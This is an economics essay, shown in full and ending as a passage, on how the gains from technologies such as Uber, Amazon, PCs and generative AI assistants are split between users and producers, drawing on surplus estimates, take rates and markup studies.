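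Some of the gain also came at the expense of taxi owners. Before Uber, a New York taxi license sold for more than $1 million, and by 2018 many sold for less than $200,000. With about 13,500 licenses, owners lost roughly $11 billion in that city alone. Part of this loss was a transfer to riders, because much of the licenses' earlier value came from a legal limit on the number of taxis, which kept cabs scarce and fares high.

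### What Uber keeps now

Uber began replacing visible surge multipliers with a single quoted fare in 2016, and later stopped paying drivers by time and distance. It now sets the fare and the driver's pay separately. For example, a ride might once have cost $20, with $15 going to the driver. If it now costs $24 and the driver gets $14, Uber's share has risen from 25 to 42 percent.

Researchers have to reconstruct Uber's share of fares from records that drivers give them. Len Sherman of Columbia Business School estimated in 2025 that Uber's take rate in the United States had risen from about 32 percent in 2022 to 42 percent by the end of 2024. Mark (2026) reports in *Uber now keeps about half the fare in a lot of cities* that Sherman's later work, which covers about 50,000 trips by three long-time drivers in Dallas, Miami and Tampa, puts the rate above 50 percent in 2026. Three drivers are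 a very small sample, and Mark's blog post is a weak source for the result.

Reuben Binns and colleagues at Oxford worked with drivers and trade union organizers in Britain to collect a broader sample, covering 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers. After Uber introduced variable pay in 2023, the median share of the fare it kept rose from 25 to 29 percent, and on some trips exceeded 50 percent. Average pay per hour, including waiting time, fell from more than £22 to just over £19 after inflation, before deducting the cost of the car. The drivers volunteered their data, so those with a grievance may be overrepresented, but the study compares the same people before and after the change, which makes that bias less serious.

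Richardson (2026), in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*, reports a court case in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven European countries. The claimed average loss in Britain is £5,300 a year since 2021, but the organization behind the case, Worker Info Exchange International, has an interest in a high figure.

Riders also face less uniform prices. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride*, a 2026 investigation, found that Uber and Lyft quote different people very different fares for the same trip. If those differences follow what each rider would be willing to pay, the companies are moving closer to the monopolist in the app example, which charges each user a separate price and leaves them no surplus. But the differences could also come from price experiments or small changes in the supply of cars. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because the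 public multiplier that made Cohen and colleagues' study possible is no longer available.

Uber attributes rising fares largely to the cost of insurance. *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation* (Chemello, 2026) argues that studies show this is only part of the explanation. Uber's accounts partly support both sides. Its operating profit in 2025 was about $5.6 billion, or 3 percent of what customers paid for rides and deliveries, so most of the money it takes from fares does go on insurance and other costs. But in 2018 it lost 6 cents per dollar customers paid, and someone had to pay for the 9-cent improvement since then.

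### Good to users first, then less so

In 2022 the writer Cory Doctorow coined the word "enshittification" for the way he thinks platforms decay. In his account, a platform starts by spending its investors' money on users. Once users find it hard to leave, the platform makes the service worse for them in order to attract businesses, such as sellers and advertisers. Once the businesses depend on those users, the platform worsens the terms for them too and keeps the value for its shareholders. Doctorow uses Amazon as a leading example. He blames weak competition and regulation rather than greed, which he says companies have always had.

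| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's take rate, sellers using its delivery service | 27.6% (2014) | close to 50% (2023) |
| Amazon's North American operating profit, share of revenue | 2.7% (2017) | 6.9% (2025) |
| Prime membership per year, in 2025 dollars | $130 (2005) | $139 (2025) |
| Uber's take rate, small samples of US drivers | 32% (2022) | about 50% (2026) |
| Uber's operating result, share of customer spending | −6% (2018) | +3% (2025) |

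The businesses and workers on these platforms fit the argument best. Sellers and drivers give up a growing share of each sale or fare, and they can't easily leave because the customers are on the platform. One seller quoted in the FTC's complaint wrote, "we have nowhere else to go and Amazon knows it." Sellers interviewed for *Amazon's Monopoly Problem Is Growing* (Knox, 2026), an article by a critic of the company, say that fees and policies have worsened since the FTC sued.

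The evidence on users is more mixed. After inflation, Prime costs only about 7 percent more than it did in 2005, and it now includes faster delivery and a video service. Quality may have fallen in other ways. The FTC accuses Amazon of replacing relevant search results with ads that steer shoppers to more expensive products. Price indexes don't record the loss when a shopper pays $5 too much because the cheaper item was on the third page. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a separate case, in which the FTC accused it of signing people up for Prime without their clear consent and making it hard to cancel. That suggests Amazon did not rely only on the service's quality to keep its members.

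Uber's riders pay more than they used to. The data company Rakuten Intelligence found that an American ride cost about 40 percent more in the spring of 2021 than a year earlier, although a shortage of drivers after the pandemic explained part of the rise. If a 40 percent increase lasted, riders would lose about 36 cents of benefit per dollar of their original spending, assuming Cohen and colleagues' average elasticity. That is roughly a quarter of the $1.57 gain, or half of the 72 cents in the New York study, so riders would still be better off than without the service.

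Neither kind of user is locked in very tightly, since a rider can compare Uber with Lyft in seconds and a shopper can open another website. Doctorow's mechanism therefore needs something else to stop rivals from winning users with lower prices. For Amazon, the FTC argues that the company punishes sellers who discount elsewhere. For ride-hailing, much of the record has a simpler explanation: Uber and Lyft both had to stop losing money. About two-thirds of the change in Uber's result since 2018 only brought it back to zero. Raising fares from below cost to cost ends a subsidy, which would have happened in a competitive market too.

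Defenders of the two companies give the same reply about all of the later increases, saying that prices and fees reflect costs such as wages, fuel, insurance and faster delivery. But Amazon's profit margin in North America has also risen. If it had stayed at its 2017 level, the company would have earned about $18 billion less in 2025, or at most $135 per American household. Costs do not explain this part of the increase, though some of it may reflect better efficiency or a fair return on warehouses that Amazon built earlier.

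Microsoft's profits gave a rough upper limit on what Windows users overpaid. If Amazon's rules also raise prices at other retailers, its profits don't give a similar limit, because the extra money shoppers pay elsewhere never reaches Amazon. Americans spend roughly $700 billion a year online with other retailers, so each 1 percent that Amazon's rules add to those prices would cost shoppers about $7 billion a year, or about $50 per household.

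## What decided how the gains were split

The table lists the cases where someone has estimated at least one side of the split. An empty cell means nobody has measured that side.

| Technology | Gain to users | Take by producers | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, US, 2006 | 2–92% of consumer spending | | Demand models | No data from years when households bought none |
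| Ford Model T, 1916 | up to $293 a car | $127 a car | Prices of similar cars; court record | Uses the price gap from Ford's best years |
| Broadcast TV, US, 1973–74 | up to $20 billion a year | $0.7 billion a year | Demand for cable; broadcasters' accounts | Cable bills don't show the value of having TV at all |
| Personal computers, US, 2004 | under 1% to 4% of consumer spending | about $27 billion a year (Intel and Microsoft, worldwide) | Demand models; company accounts | Gain depends on the assumed shape of demand |
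| PC processors, 1993–2004 | $2,978 billion | $408 billion | Simulated market, all future years | Assumed number of customers sets the totals |
| Cell phones, US, mid-1990s | $24–50 billion a year | at most a tenth of users' gain | Prices across 30 cities | Includes business users |
| Mobile phones, Rwanda, 2005–08 | $168–194 million | $108–126 million | Call records | Omits text messages and operators' fixed costs |
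| Apple devices and services, 2025 | | $133 billion a year | Company accounts | Says nothing about owners |
| Search engines, US, 2017 | $500–17,530 a user | under $180 a user | Hypothetical choices; Alphabet's revenue | Answers vary 35-fold with the question |
| Facebook, US, 2017–18 | $60–1,188 a user | about $50 a user | Surveys; paid deactivation | Paying and accepting give different answers |
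| Online shopping, US, 2017 | 14 cents per dollar spent | 1.4 cents (Amazon) | Card payments; Amazon's accounts | Model allows sellers no profit |
| Ride-hailing, US, mid-2010s | $0.72–1.57 per dollar of fares | loss of about 20 cents (Uber, worldwide) | Response to changing fares | Higher figure gives riders only minutes to adjust |

In every row with both figures, users gained more than producers. The gap is narrowest at the low end of the Facebook estimates, at $10 a year, and widest for television, where users gained almost thirty times as much as producers. The profit figures come mostly from company accounts, while users' gains are mostly inferred, so most of the uncertainty is in the figures for users. The third column also leaves out investors' losses on failed competitors, so producers as a group did worse than it suggests.

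### Copying and scarce complements

In his influential paper *Profiting from technological innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece tried to explain why innovating companies often earn little from their inventions while customers, imitators and other companies benefit. Part of his answer is that rivals can usually copy an invention because patents seldom give full protection.

The rest concerns complementary assets, the other things a company needs to sell the invention, such as factories, shops, repair services or software. Some are generic. Many factories can make running shoes, for example, so the designer of a new shoe can hire one on ordinary terms. Others suit only one kind of product and belong to a few firms. If an invention is easy to copy and one company controls an asset that every seller needs, that company could take all the profit.

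In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the paper, Teece illustrates this with the CAT scanner, which builds cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays. The British company EMI invented it and brought it to the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed a great deal of training and servicing to use the machine, and EMI was slow to realize this. General Electric and Technicare, which already sold and serviced medical equipment, developed their own scanners, and EMI had lost its lead by 1978. In 1979, EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize for the invention, and the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a rescue by another company.

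Teece's analysis of the IBM PC, his other main case, has held up less well. IBM used ordinary parts and published enough technical information for other companies to sell some 3,000 compatible products by mid-1983. Teece considered the machine a great success, though he noted that compatible computers were starting to hold back IBM's growth. He also quoted an industry participant who thought that "the profit and the power" lay with retail distributors. The large profits eventually went to Microsoft and Intel, because nearly every PC needed their products. Teece's theory explains this outcome, but he did not predict which parts would become scarce.

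His theory is about how companies divide profits among themselves. A scarce complement doesn't always cost users much. Google pays to be the default search engine on Apple's phones, but people who search pay nothing. Riders, by contrast, paid for most of the value of New York's taxi licenses.

### Microprocessors and shipping containers

In a 2025 essay for Colossus, an investment publication, the retired venture investor Jerry Neumann compares microprocessors with shipping containers, which he thinks changed the world equally. Microprocessors made thousands of founders, employees and investors rich, but hardly anyone who invested in containers got rich, and the gains from containers went to companies that shipped goods and to their customers. He argues that AI will resemble containers.

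Neumann argues that startups had years to establish themselves because the personal computer took large manufacturers by surprise. Intel's engineers invented the microprocessor in 1971 because they didn't want to design calculator chips from scratch every time. Hobbyists then used it to build computers that IBM and other large manufacturers saw no reason to make, and the *New York Times* mentioned personal computers only four times in 1976. Chip prices fell over the same period, as a rival's $25 chip forced Intel to charge less than the $360 list price of its 8080.

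Containers did not give their pioneer such a head start. Malcom McLean's company, later called SeaLand, launched the first container ship in 1956, using surplus wartime ships. Containers would obviously save time and labor, but it was unclear whether McLean could overcome the unions, ports and regulators. When success began to look likely, around 1965, every large shipping line entered the business. Capacity exceeded demand for years, and the lines fought a rate war that ended in mergers and cartels. McLean sold out in January 1969. Cheap shipping later helped IKEA grow from a provincial Scandinavian firm into the world's largest furniture retailer, and helped Walmart keep smaller inventories.

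The essay gives figures for how quickly households adopted electricity and PCs, the number of container ships, freight costs and trade. It also reports one investor's return: Daniel Ludwig bought $8.5 million of shares in McLean's company at $8.50 each in 1965 and sold them at $50 four years later. It has no figures for the profits of shipping lines as a group, retailers' savings or shoppers' gains. Neumann only asserts that customers kept the value of containers and that startups captured the value of computing.

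The evidence on processors contradicts Neumann's claim about computing. In Goettler and Gordon's model of the processor market, customers received 88 percent of the gains, and the remaining 12 percent was enough to make many people very rich. The presence or absence of large fortunes therefore doesn't show whether producers or households received most of the gains. By Neumann's account, sea freight costs began to fall steeply only around 1980, some fifteen years after the big shipping lines moved in.

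His point about speed is more convincing. If established companies see an opportunity as soon as the inventor does, they copy it before the inventor can build a lead. In Nordhaus's model this means a higher decay rate, which lowers the innovator's lifetime share. But catching established companies by surprise protects only some firms. By 1983 more than 70 firms were making computer disk drives, and their valuations collapsed.

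### Networks, durable goods and personal prices

A network effect can protect a company long after rivals have learned to copy its product, as it did for Windows. Regulators can weaken that protection by making rival networks connect on reasonable terms, as in Björkegren's simulations of Rwanda.

Switching costs have a similar effect. Leaving the iPhone is much harder than leaving Uber, and in 2025 Apple's operating profit was 32 percent of its revenue, while Uber's was 3 percent of what its customers paid. Switching costs are only one reason for that difference, since Apple's phones also differ more from their rivals than one car ride does from another.

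Competition mattered more for phone calls than for processors. A capable rival would have raised Rwandan users' share of the gains from 50 percent to between 63 and 68 percent, while AMD's presence raised processor customers' share only from 83 to 88 percent. A likely reason is that Intel also had to compete with the chips it had already sold, whereas callers pay for every call. AI subscribers are more like callers than chip owners, because they keep nothing when they stop paying.

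Most of the companies in the table charged all their customers about the same price, which left a large surplus to the people who valued the product most, such as the buyers of Intel's newest chips. Microsoft got around this by selling servers to businesses, and Uber may be doing the same with individual fares. If sellers learn to set a separate price for each customer, only competition would preserve that surplus.

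### The stage of a product's life

Teece drew on earlier research to argue that competition changes once an industry settles on a dominant design. Before that, makers compete by trying out different designs, which they produce in small numbers and sell at high prices. Afterwards they compete mainly on price and invest in specialized machinery for mass production. Ford's Model T was one of his examples, and the steep fall in car prices up to 1918 fits the theory.

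The split varies more later. Neumann argues that when a technology matures, the surviving companies raise prices and let quality slip. Amazon partly fits, since its North American profit per dollar of sales rose about fourfold between 2017 and 2025. But the surviving carmakers didn't take back buyers' earlier gains. This may be because someone replacing a car could buy from any maker, whereas Amazon's rules, if the FTC is right, also keep prices up on other sites.

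### Have producers kept more since 1980?

Nordhaus's estimate that innovators kept about 2 percent of the gains uses data that end in 2001, and may not describe companies today. The best-known evidence against applying it today is the rise in markups, meaning prices relative to the cost of producing one more unit. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, estimated that the average markup of listed American companies rose from 21 percent above cost in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. The median markup didn't change. A minority of companies raised their markups by a lot, and sales shifted toward companies that already had high markups. Average profits rose from 1 percent of sales to 8 percent.

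Accounts don't show the cost of one more unit, so De Loecker and colleagues calculated the markup as

markup = θ × sales ÷ cost of goods sold.

θ is the percentage by which output rises when a company uses 1 percent more of the inputs it can easily adjust. The researchers estimated it for each sector and year. A company with sales of $150, costs of $100 and a θ of 0.85 has a markup of 1.275, or 27.5 percent above cost.

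Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment with the same title, found that the code behind the result left out 27 percent of the available observations, and that the article didn't mention this. Most of the missing companies had not reported their selling and administrative expenses separately, which accounting rules don't require. They included Ford, Delta Airlines and UPS in some years. These companies tended to have low markups, increasingly so over time, so leaving them out made the average markup rise faster.

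With the missing observations restored, the average markup still reached about the same level in 2016, but it rose slowly until 2008, and the later jump came almost entirely from finance and insurance. Much of that jump was due to accounting. The database counts the interest a financial company earns as sales but usually doesn't count the interest it pays as a cost. This method raised the estimated markup of the mortgage company Fannie Mae from 267 percent in 2011 to 2,130 percent in 2016. Without finance and insurance, the average markup rose only from just under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35.

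De Loecker and colleagues replied that the comment's results came from small drug companies with high costs and almost no sales. The Japanese economics blog himaginary (2025) reproduces the reply's abstract and summarizes Benkard and colleagues' answer in *市場支配力の増加とそれがマクロ経済において持つ意味*. Dropping only those companies still leaves a rise half as large as the original. Benkard and colleagues also removed the entire drug industry and got nearly the same result as before, which seems to answer the objection decisively.

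The dispute continues. In a newer survey, *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, De Loecker and Eeckhout maintain that markups and profits have risen in the United States and elsewhere since 1980. Baker and Scott Morton argue in ProMarket that several studies using different methods point to growing market power, so the case doesn't depend on one dataset. Both sides accept that the highest markups have risen and that sales have moved toward high-markup companies, though Benkard and colleagues find about half as much growth at the top. They also find that the typical existing company's markup fell, which is hard to reconcile with a general decline in competition. Both series end in 2016, before Amazon's and Uber's margins improved.

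Even the larger estimate would not by itself overturn the historical pattern for fast-improving products. A rise from 1.21 to 1.61 means that buyers pay a third more for something that costs the same to make. Quality-adjusted PC prices fell by 25 percent a year, so an increase of that size would cancel about one year of that decline, though it would matter far more for a product that hardly improves.

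Higher markups also don't translate directly into a larger innovator's share, because they have to cover fixed costs such as research. The 7-point rise in profits is a better guide. Assuming, generously, that all of it was a reward for innovation, innovators in Nordhaus's model could earn that much if they kept half of each cost saving at first and lost a tenth of their advantage each year, with productivity growing as it did in his data. Their lifetime share would then be about 20 percent instead of 2. The true figure could be higher, because profits are a larger fraction of the economy's output than of companies' sales, or much lower, because many of the extra profits may have nothing to do with innovation. If the share did rise to about 20 percent, the claim that innovators keep 2 percent would be badly out of date, but they would still get the smaller part of the gains.

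### Which households gained

People often assume that innovations eventually reach everyone, because the rich buy a new product first and pay for its development, and mass production then makes it cheap. In *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations*, Jaravel (2018) tested this assumption for everyday shopping, using barcode records from about 50,000 American households between 2004 and 2015. The records covered the kinds of goods sold in grocery, drug and department stores.

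Prices for the poorest fifth of households rose 0.66 percentage points a year faster than prices for the richest fifth. Counting the value of new products widened the gap to 0.88 points. Over everything households buy, including housing and services, the gap was 0.37 points a year, which adds up to about 4 percent over eleven years.

Jaravel argues that companies develop products for the customers whose spending is growing fastest. As incomes at the top grew, companies introduced more goods for richer households, and the added competition pushed down the prices of similar goods already on sale. Organic spinach cost 60 percent more than ordinary spinach in 2004 and 7 percent more in 2015.

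To check that demand was the cause, Jaravel used changes in the size of age, education, racial and regional groups, which buy different products. Where these changes made demand grow 1 percentage point faster, prices of existing products rose 0.42 points a year more slowly. This effect explains more than half of the inflation gap between rich and poor.

In *Distributional Consumer Price Indices*, Jaravel later used the official method to build price indexes for each income group, and estimated that inequality in real incomes has grown about 45 percent faster than official figures show. Gindelsky and Martin (2026), in *Rethinking inflation inequality*, found much smaller gaps between income groups when they used the price data behind the national accounts instead of the consumer price index. Financial services became more expensive in those data, and richer households buy more of them. The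 gap in Jaravel's barcode records is harder to dismiss because those records show what each group paid, but they cover only part of household spending.

Some consumer technologies fit Jaravel's pattern. Online shopping benefited richer households most, and Eizenberg found something similar for Intel's Pentium M. Free services are the main exception. Poor and rich users put similar dollar values on Facebook. A company that charges nothing has less reason to design its product for people who can pay more, although advertisers value richer users.

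### How long ordinary households waited

According to Neumann's essay, electricity and the personal computer each took almost 30 years to reach half of American households. Cars and cell phones were also slow to become mass products.

Waiting reduces what a household gains over its lifetime, even if it eventually gets a better product for less money. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a benefit that starts fifteen years from now is worth about half as much as the same benefit starting today. Estimates for a single late year, such as 2004 for the PC or 2006 for electricity, leave out the years when most households didn't have the product.

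Households usually waited much longer to get a technology at all than to get later improvements to it. Chip prices fell so fast after each launch that a household with a computer could soon afford last year's best processor. Free services such as Facebook also spread quickly, partly because many households had already paid for the computer and internet connection that early users needed.

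## How much AI assistants are worth to their users

Generative AI, software that writes text or makes images on request, reached half of American adults about two and a half years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, far sooner than electricity or the personal computer reached half of households. Most people use it for free, so sales are a poor measure of what they gain. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) instead asked people whether they would give up generative AI for a stated sum of money, a method earlier studies had applied to Facebook.

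### The Stanford surveys

The researchers, three of whom work at Stanford University, surveyed 1,491 American users of generative AI in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. They recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and set quotas so that the samples matched the census by age, gender and ethnicity. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a single sum picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The offers were hypothetical, so nobody received the money or had to stop using AI.

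The share of people who turn down each sum traces out a demand curve, and the area under it is the mean willingness to accept (WTA). It was $98 a month in 2025 and $124.50 in 2026. The researchers multiplied the 2026 figure by their estimate of the number of users:

115.33 million users × $124.50 × 12 months = $172.3 billion a year.

The same calculation for 2025 gives $116.2 billion. A third survey, of 2,000 people in July 2026, raised the total to $183 billion, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*. The value per user had slipped slightly since March, so the increase came from new users. The total implies more than 122 million users.

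The $183 billion is a little under 1 percent of American consumer spending, close to the 1.06 percent that Dolfen and colleagues estimated for online shopping in 2017. This figure for AI is already net of subscription fees, because someone who gives up AI for a month also stops paying for it.

### A small group holds most of the value

In March 2026, half of users would have given up every AI tool for a month for $11.48 or less. If all 115 million users valued AI at that median of $11.48 a month, the total would be about $16 billion a year instead of $172 billion. In 2017, with real money at stake, the typical Facebook user wanted $38 to leave for a month.

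The mean is much higher because a few people want a great deal. Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted a logit curve to the answers, in which the share of users who keep AI when offered p dollars is

1 / (1 + (p/m)^β).

Here m is the median, and β measures how quickly the refusal rate falls as the offer grows. The paper doesn't report β, but a median of $11.48 and a mean of $124.50 imply that it is about 0.41. The appendix reports that making the offer about 2.7 times larger raised the chance of acceptance by 8.7 percentage points on average, close to the 8.5 that a β of 0.41 implies.

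On this curve, about 29 percent of users would refuse $100, and they receive more than 90 percent of the estimated surplus. The other 71 percent gain an average of about $13 a month each. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, has a similar impression of everyday life. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026), he writes that people who like AI see it as a way to make fun images or as a better Google Search, and he calls these benefits very small.

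### The $500 limit

Because β is below 1, the area under the curve has no finite limit. The stretch between $500 and $1,000 is twice as wide as the one between $250 and $500 and only about a fifth lower, so it adds more to the total. The stretch from $1,000 to $2,000 would add more still. The total therefore depends on where the researchers stop, as in the studies of Uber and cell phones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues stopped at $500, their highest offer.

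| Curve stops at | Mean per month | Total per year, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $65 | $90 billion |
| $400 | $106 | $147 billion |
| $500 (published) | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | $202 | $280 billion |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their choice conservative because the calculation assigns a value of no more than $500 to the 12 percent of respondents who refused even that amount. If all of them had wanted $1,000, the mean would rise by 12 percent of $500, or $60. But the fitted curve implies that about 18 percent would refuse $500, compared with the 12 percent who did, so it overstates refusals near the top of the range. Some refusals may be protests, as Sunstein suspects of answers about social media. A person who refuses $500 for a month without chatbots might be a programmer who would lose much more than that in income, or someone who dislikes the question.

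### How much the value has grown

The paper reports that the total grew by almost 50 percent between the two surveys, but most of that growth comes from differences in how the researchers calculated the two totals.

The first difference is where the curve stops. Collis, in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, a set of slides by one of the researchers, lists the share of people who kept AI at each offer in an earlier survey:

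| Offer | $1 | $3 | $7 | $20 | $55 | $150 | $400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept AI | 55.9% | 50.6% | 46.5% | 42.1% | 28.4% | 27.5% | 12.2% |

A logit curve fitted to these shares and cut off at $400 has a mean of about $98 and a median of about $3.50, almost exactly the paper's figures for July 2025. The 2025 mean therefore appears to exclude any value above $400, while the 2026 mean includes values up to $500. If both curves stop at $400, the mean value per user rose from $98 to $106, or 8 percent rather than 27 percent.

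The second difference is the number of users. Brynjolfsson and colleagues took adoption rates from surveys by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. For July 2025 they used the February 2025 rate of 48 percent of adults, but by August the rate was 55 percent. Using the August rate would raise the number of users in the first survey from 99 million to 113 million and the total from $116 billion to $133 billion. For March 2026 they used the November 2025 rate of 56 percent.

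With the same limit and the closer adoption rate, the total grew from $133 billion to $147 billion, or about 10 percent. The paper notes that the dates of the surveys and the adoption figures don't match exactly, but not that the mismatch affects the total this much.

The median is better evidence that AI became more useful to ordinary users, because it doesn't depend on where the curve stops. It rose from $3.39 to $11.48 in eight months. In the earlier survey, 44 percent of users would have given up AI for a month for one dollar, compared with about 27 percent on the fitted curve for 2026.

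### Who answered, and what they were asked

People who take online surveys for money probably use AI more than most. About 25 percent of the Stanford sample had a paid subscription, including those whose employer paid. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) found from card payments that 2.9 percent of American consumers, or about 5 percent of users, were paying for a major AI service in April 2026. Household card records omit subscriptions bought by employers, but these are unlikely to explain a fivefold gap. In the Stanford sample, 44 percent said they used AI regularly. If the true share is lower, the mean value estimated from the sample is too high, because regular users value AI far more than others.

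The hypothetical question could bias the estimate in either direction. In Collis's slides, Facebook users valued the service 3.5 times higher when real money was at stake, which would make the AI estimate too low. But Sunstein's hypothetical survey found a much higher value for Facebook than the experiment that paid people to leave, which would make the AI estimate too high.

The total leaves out some value. Respondents may not have been thinking of the generative AI that now works inside search engines and customer service systems. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also suggest that people would want more than twelve times the monthly sum to go without AI for a year. The user count excludes adults aged 65 and over.

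The total may be too high, mainly because it measures willingness to accept (WTA), the amount users would want in return for giving up the service. Facebook users in Sunstein's survey wanted about 20 times as much to leave the service as they would pay to use it. Nobody knows the ratio for AI, but the low share of users who pay suggests that it is also large.

### What people use AI for, and who values it most

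Most people use assistants to look things up. The table shows what respondents to the March 2026 survey used them for. The last column shows how much less likely people with each use were to accept money to give AI up than otherwise similar people without it.

| Use | Share of users | Less likely to give AI up by |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking information | 84% | 7.4 points |
| Practical guidance, such as how-to advice or tutoring | 55% | 4.6 points |
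| Writing and translation | 54% | no clear difference |
| Technical help, such as programming or math | 40% | 6.4 points |
| Images, video and other media | 36% | no clear difference |
| Self-expression, such as chat, reflection or role play | 22% | 4.3 points |

These answers agree with usage records. A 2025 study of ChatGPT conversations by Aaron Chatterji and co-authors found that the first three uses accounted for more than three-quarters of consumers' messages. Writing is among the most common uses, but it does not make people much more eager to keep AI, perhaps because they can write without it, though more slowly.

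ChatGPT was the most popular assistant in both years, but its lead narrowed. In the earlier survey, 85 percent of users had used ChatGPT, 51 percent Google's Gemini and 13 percent Anthropic's Claude. In March 2026 the figures were 81, 55 and 19 percent. The average person used 2.6 AI products, and people who used many didn't value AI more than people who used one. The researchers also found no clear differences in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued AI. The $124.50 is the value of having any assistant at all, so no single company could charge that much while its rivals offered something similar for less.

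How often people use AI affected its value to them more than anything else the researchers measured. The median value was $36.90 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent ones. Men valued AI $9.40 more than women, people who used it at work $9.10 more than those who didn't, and Asian users $19.40 more than white users. Value also rose by $6 with each standard deviation of age, although Egan and colleagues found that young people were more likely to pay for AI.

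These comparisons hold the other characteristics constant, including how people use AI, which hides part of the difference between groups. With only age, income and other background characteristics taken into account, women were 11 percentage points more likely than men to accept an offer. The gap falls to 7 points when women are compared with men who use AI equally often and in similar ways, so about a third of it exists because the women in the sample used AI less. People outside cities were 6 points more likely to accept, but this difference also disappears after adjusting for AI use, as does the modest effect of higher income. The comparisons that don't adjust for AI use are more informative about which households gain, since using a tool more is one of the main ways to gain more from it.

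Even on that comparison, income made little difference among users. In this respect, AI is closer to Facebook than to online shopping. But the survey leaves out people who don't use AI, and they gain nothing directly.

In the sample, 49 percent used AI at work. On average, respondents said that AI supported 20 percent of their work, and 12 percent said it supported more than half. As with search engines, some of the value of using AI at work goes to employers.

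### The comparison with revenue

Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that consumers capture most of the gains from generative AI, because consumer surplus is far larger than companies' revenue. They say OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft earned $14.2 billion from consumers worldwide in 2025.

In a July 2025 press release, the market research company Gartner (2025) forecast that worldwide spending on generative AI models would reach $14.2 billion that year. This total covers all suppliers and consists of $13.1 billion for general-purpose models and $1.1 billion for models specialized by industry or task. A Gartner analyst described the general-purpose models as the largest area of spending "by organizations", so the total is mostly a forecast of business spending, not a record of what households paid for chatbots. Gartner (2026) later lowered the figure for 2025 to $13.0 billion and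 forecast $28.3 billion for 2026.

Actual revenue in 2026 has been much higher. Anthropic took in nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, as Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026). *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at about $17 billion, 1.7 times OpenAI's. Together the two companies earned about $27 billion that quarter, an annual rate of $108 billion.

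OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue figures are not quite comparable. When a customer buys AI through a cloud company for $100, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales (Mills 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). At the end of September, OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year by its own method and $70 billion by Anthropic's.

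The $108 billion and the $183 billion don't show that the companies' share has shot up, because the revenue is worldwide and much of it comes from businesses that use AI to write software or answer customers. A better comparison would use only what American households pay, which the companies don't publish. However, we can estimate a rough ceiling for ChatGPT, which passed 100 million paying users in December 2026. If they pay no more than $30 a month, as nearly all the American subscribers in Egan and colleagues' data do, subscriptions bring in at most about $36 billion a year. Advertising adds about $3 billion. Even if all of this were profit and came from Americans, users would keep about 82 percent of the combined gain if their surplus is $183 billion, and 70 percent if it is $90 billion, the estimate with a $200 limit. Including other companies' consumer sales would lower these shares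 somewhat, but leaving out foreign subscribers, who are probably the majority, would raise them.

### The 93 percent figure

An earlier version of this comparison is often quoted as a precise share. In a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI*, Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated that Americans received $97 billion of consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024, while the main companies earned about $7 billion from it in the United States. In his slides, Collis divides the $97 billion by the $104 billion total to get a consumer share of 93 percent.

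The $97 billion is the product of 82.3 million users, $98 a month and 12 months. The slides date the survey behind the $98 to the end of 2024, but the paper gives the same mean for July 2025. In a smaller survey of 502 people in December 2024, also mentioned in the paper, the median user would have given up AI for 52 cents. The researchers took this to mean that valuations had been minimal in earlier periods. The 93 percent may therefore compare the value of AI in 2025 with revenue from 2024. But even if the surplus in 2024 was only a quarter of the estimate, users would still have received most of the value, 78 percent.

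A more basic problem is that revenue isn't producer surplus, because AI companies pay out most of what they receive, above all for computing. 凤凰网's *AI红利究竟被谁吃了？* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on Anthropic's prospectus, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55 percent of its $16.3 billion revenue. The rest had to cover staff and everything else. Some of the money spent on computing becomes profit for chipmakers and cloud companies, which are also producers.

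OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Its revenue was about $10 billion, so it lost about $1.35 for every dollar it took in. Uber's investors added only 20 cents to each dollar riders paid in 2015, although much of OpenAI's money goes into developing future models and not into serving today's users. Investors are therefore paying for part of what users gain today, which can't continue indefinitely.

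Treating revenue as producer surplus overstates the companies' share, while measuring users' gains by willingness to accept (WTA) understates it, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel. The paper also presents its result as consistent with Nordhaus's estimate, which it gives as about 3 percent for innovators, but the two ratios measure different things, so neither confirms the other.

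### Krugman and Smith

The surplus estimates are hard to reconcile with public opinion. In a September 2026 *Wall Street Journal* poll, only 28 percent of Americans wanted AI to move ahead at full speed. In *One More Reason Americans Hate AI* (September 30, 2026), the economist Krugman argued that people dislike AI partly because it gives them no benefit.

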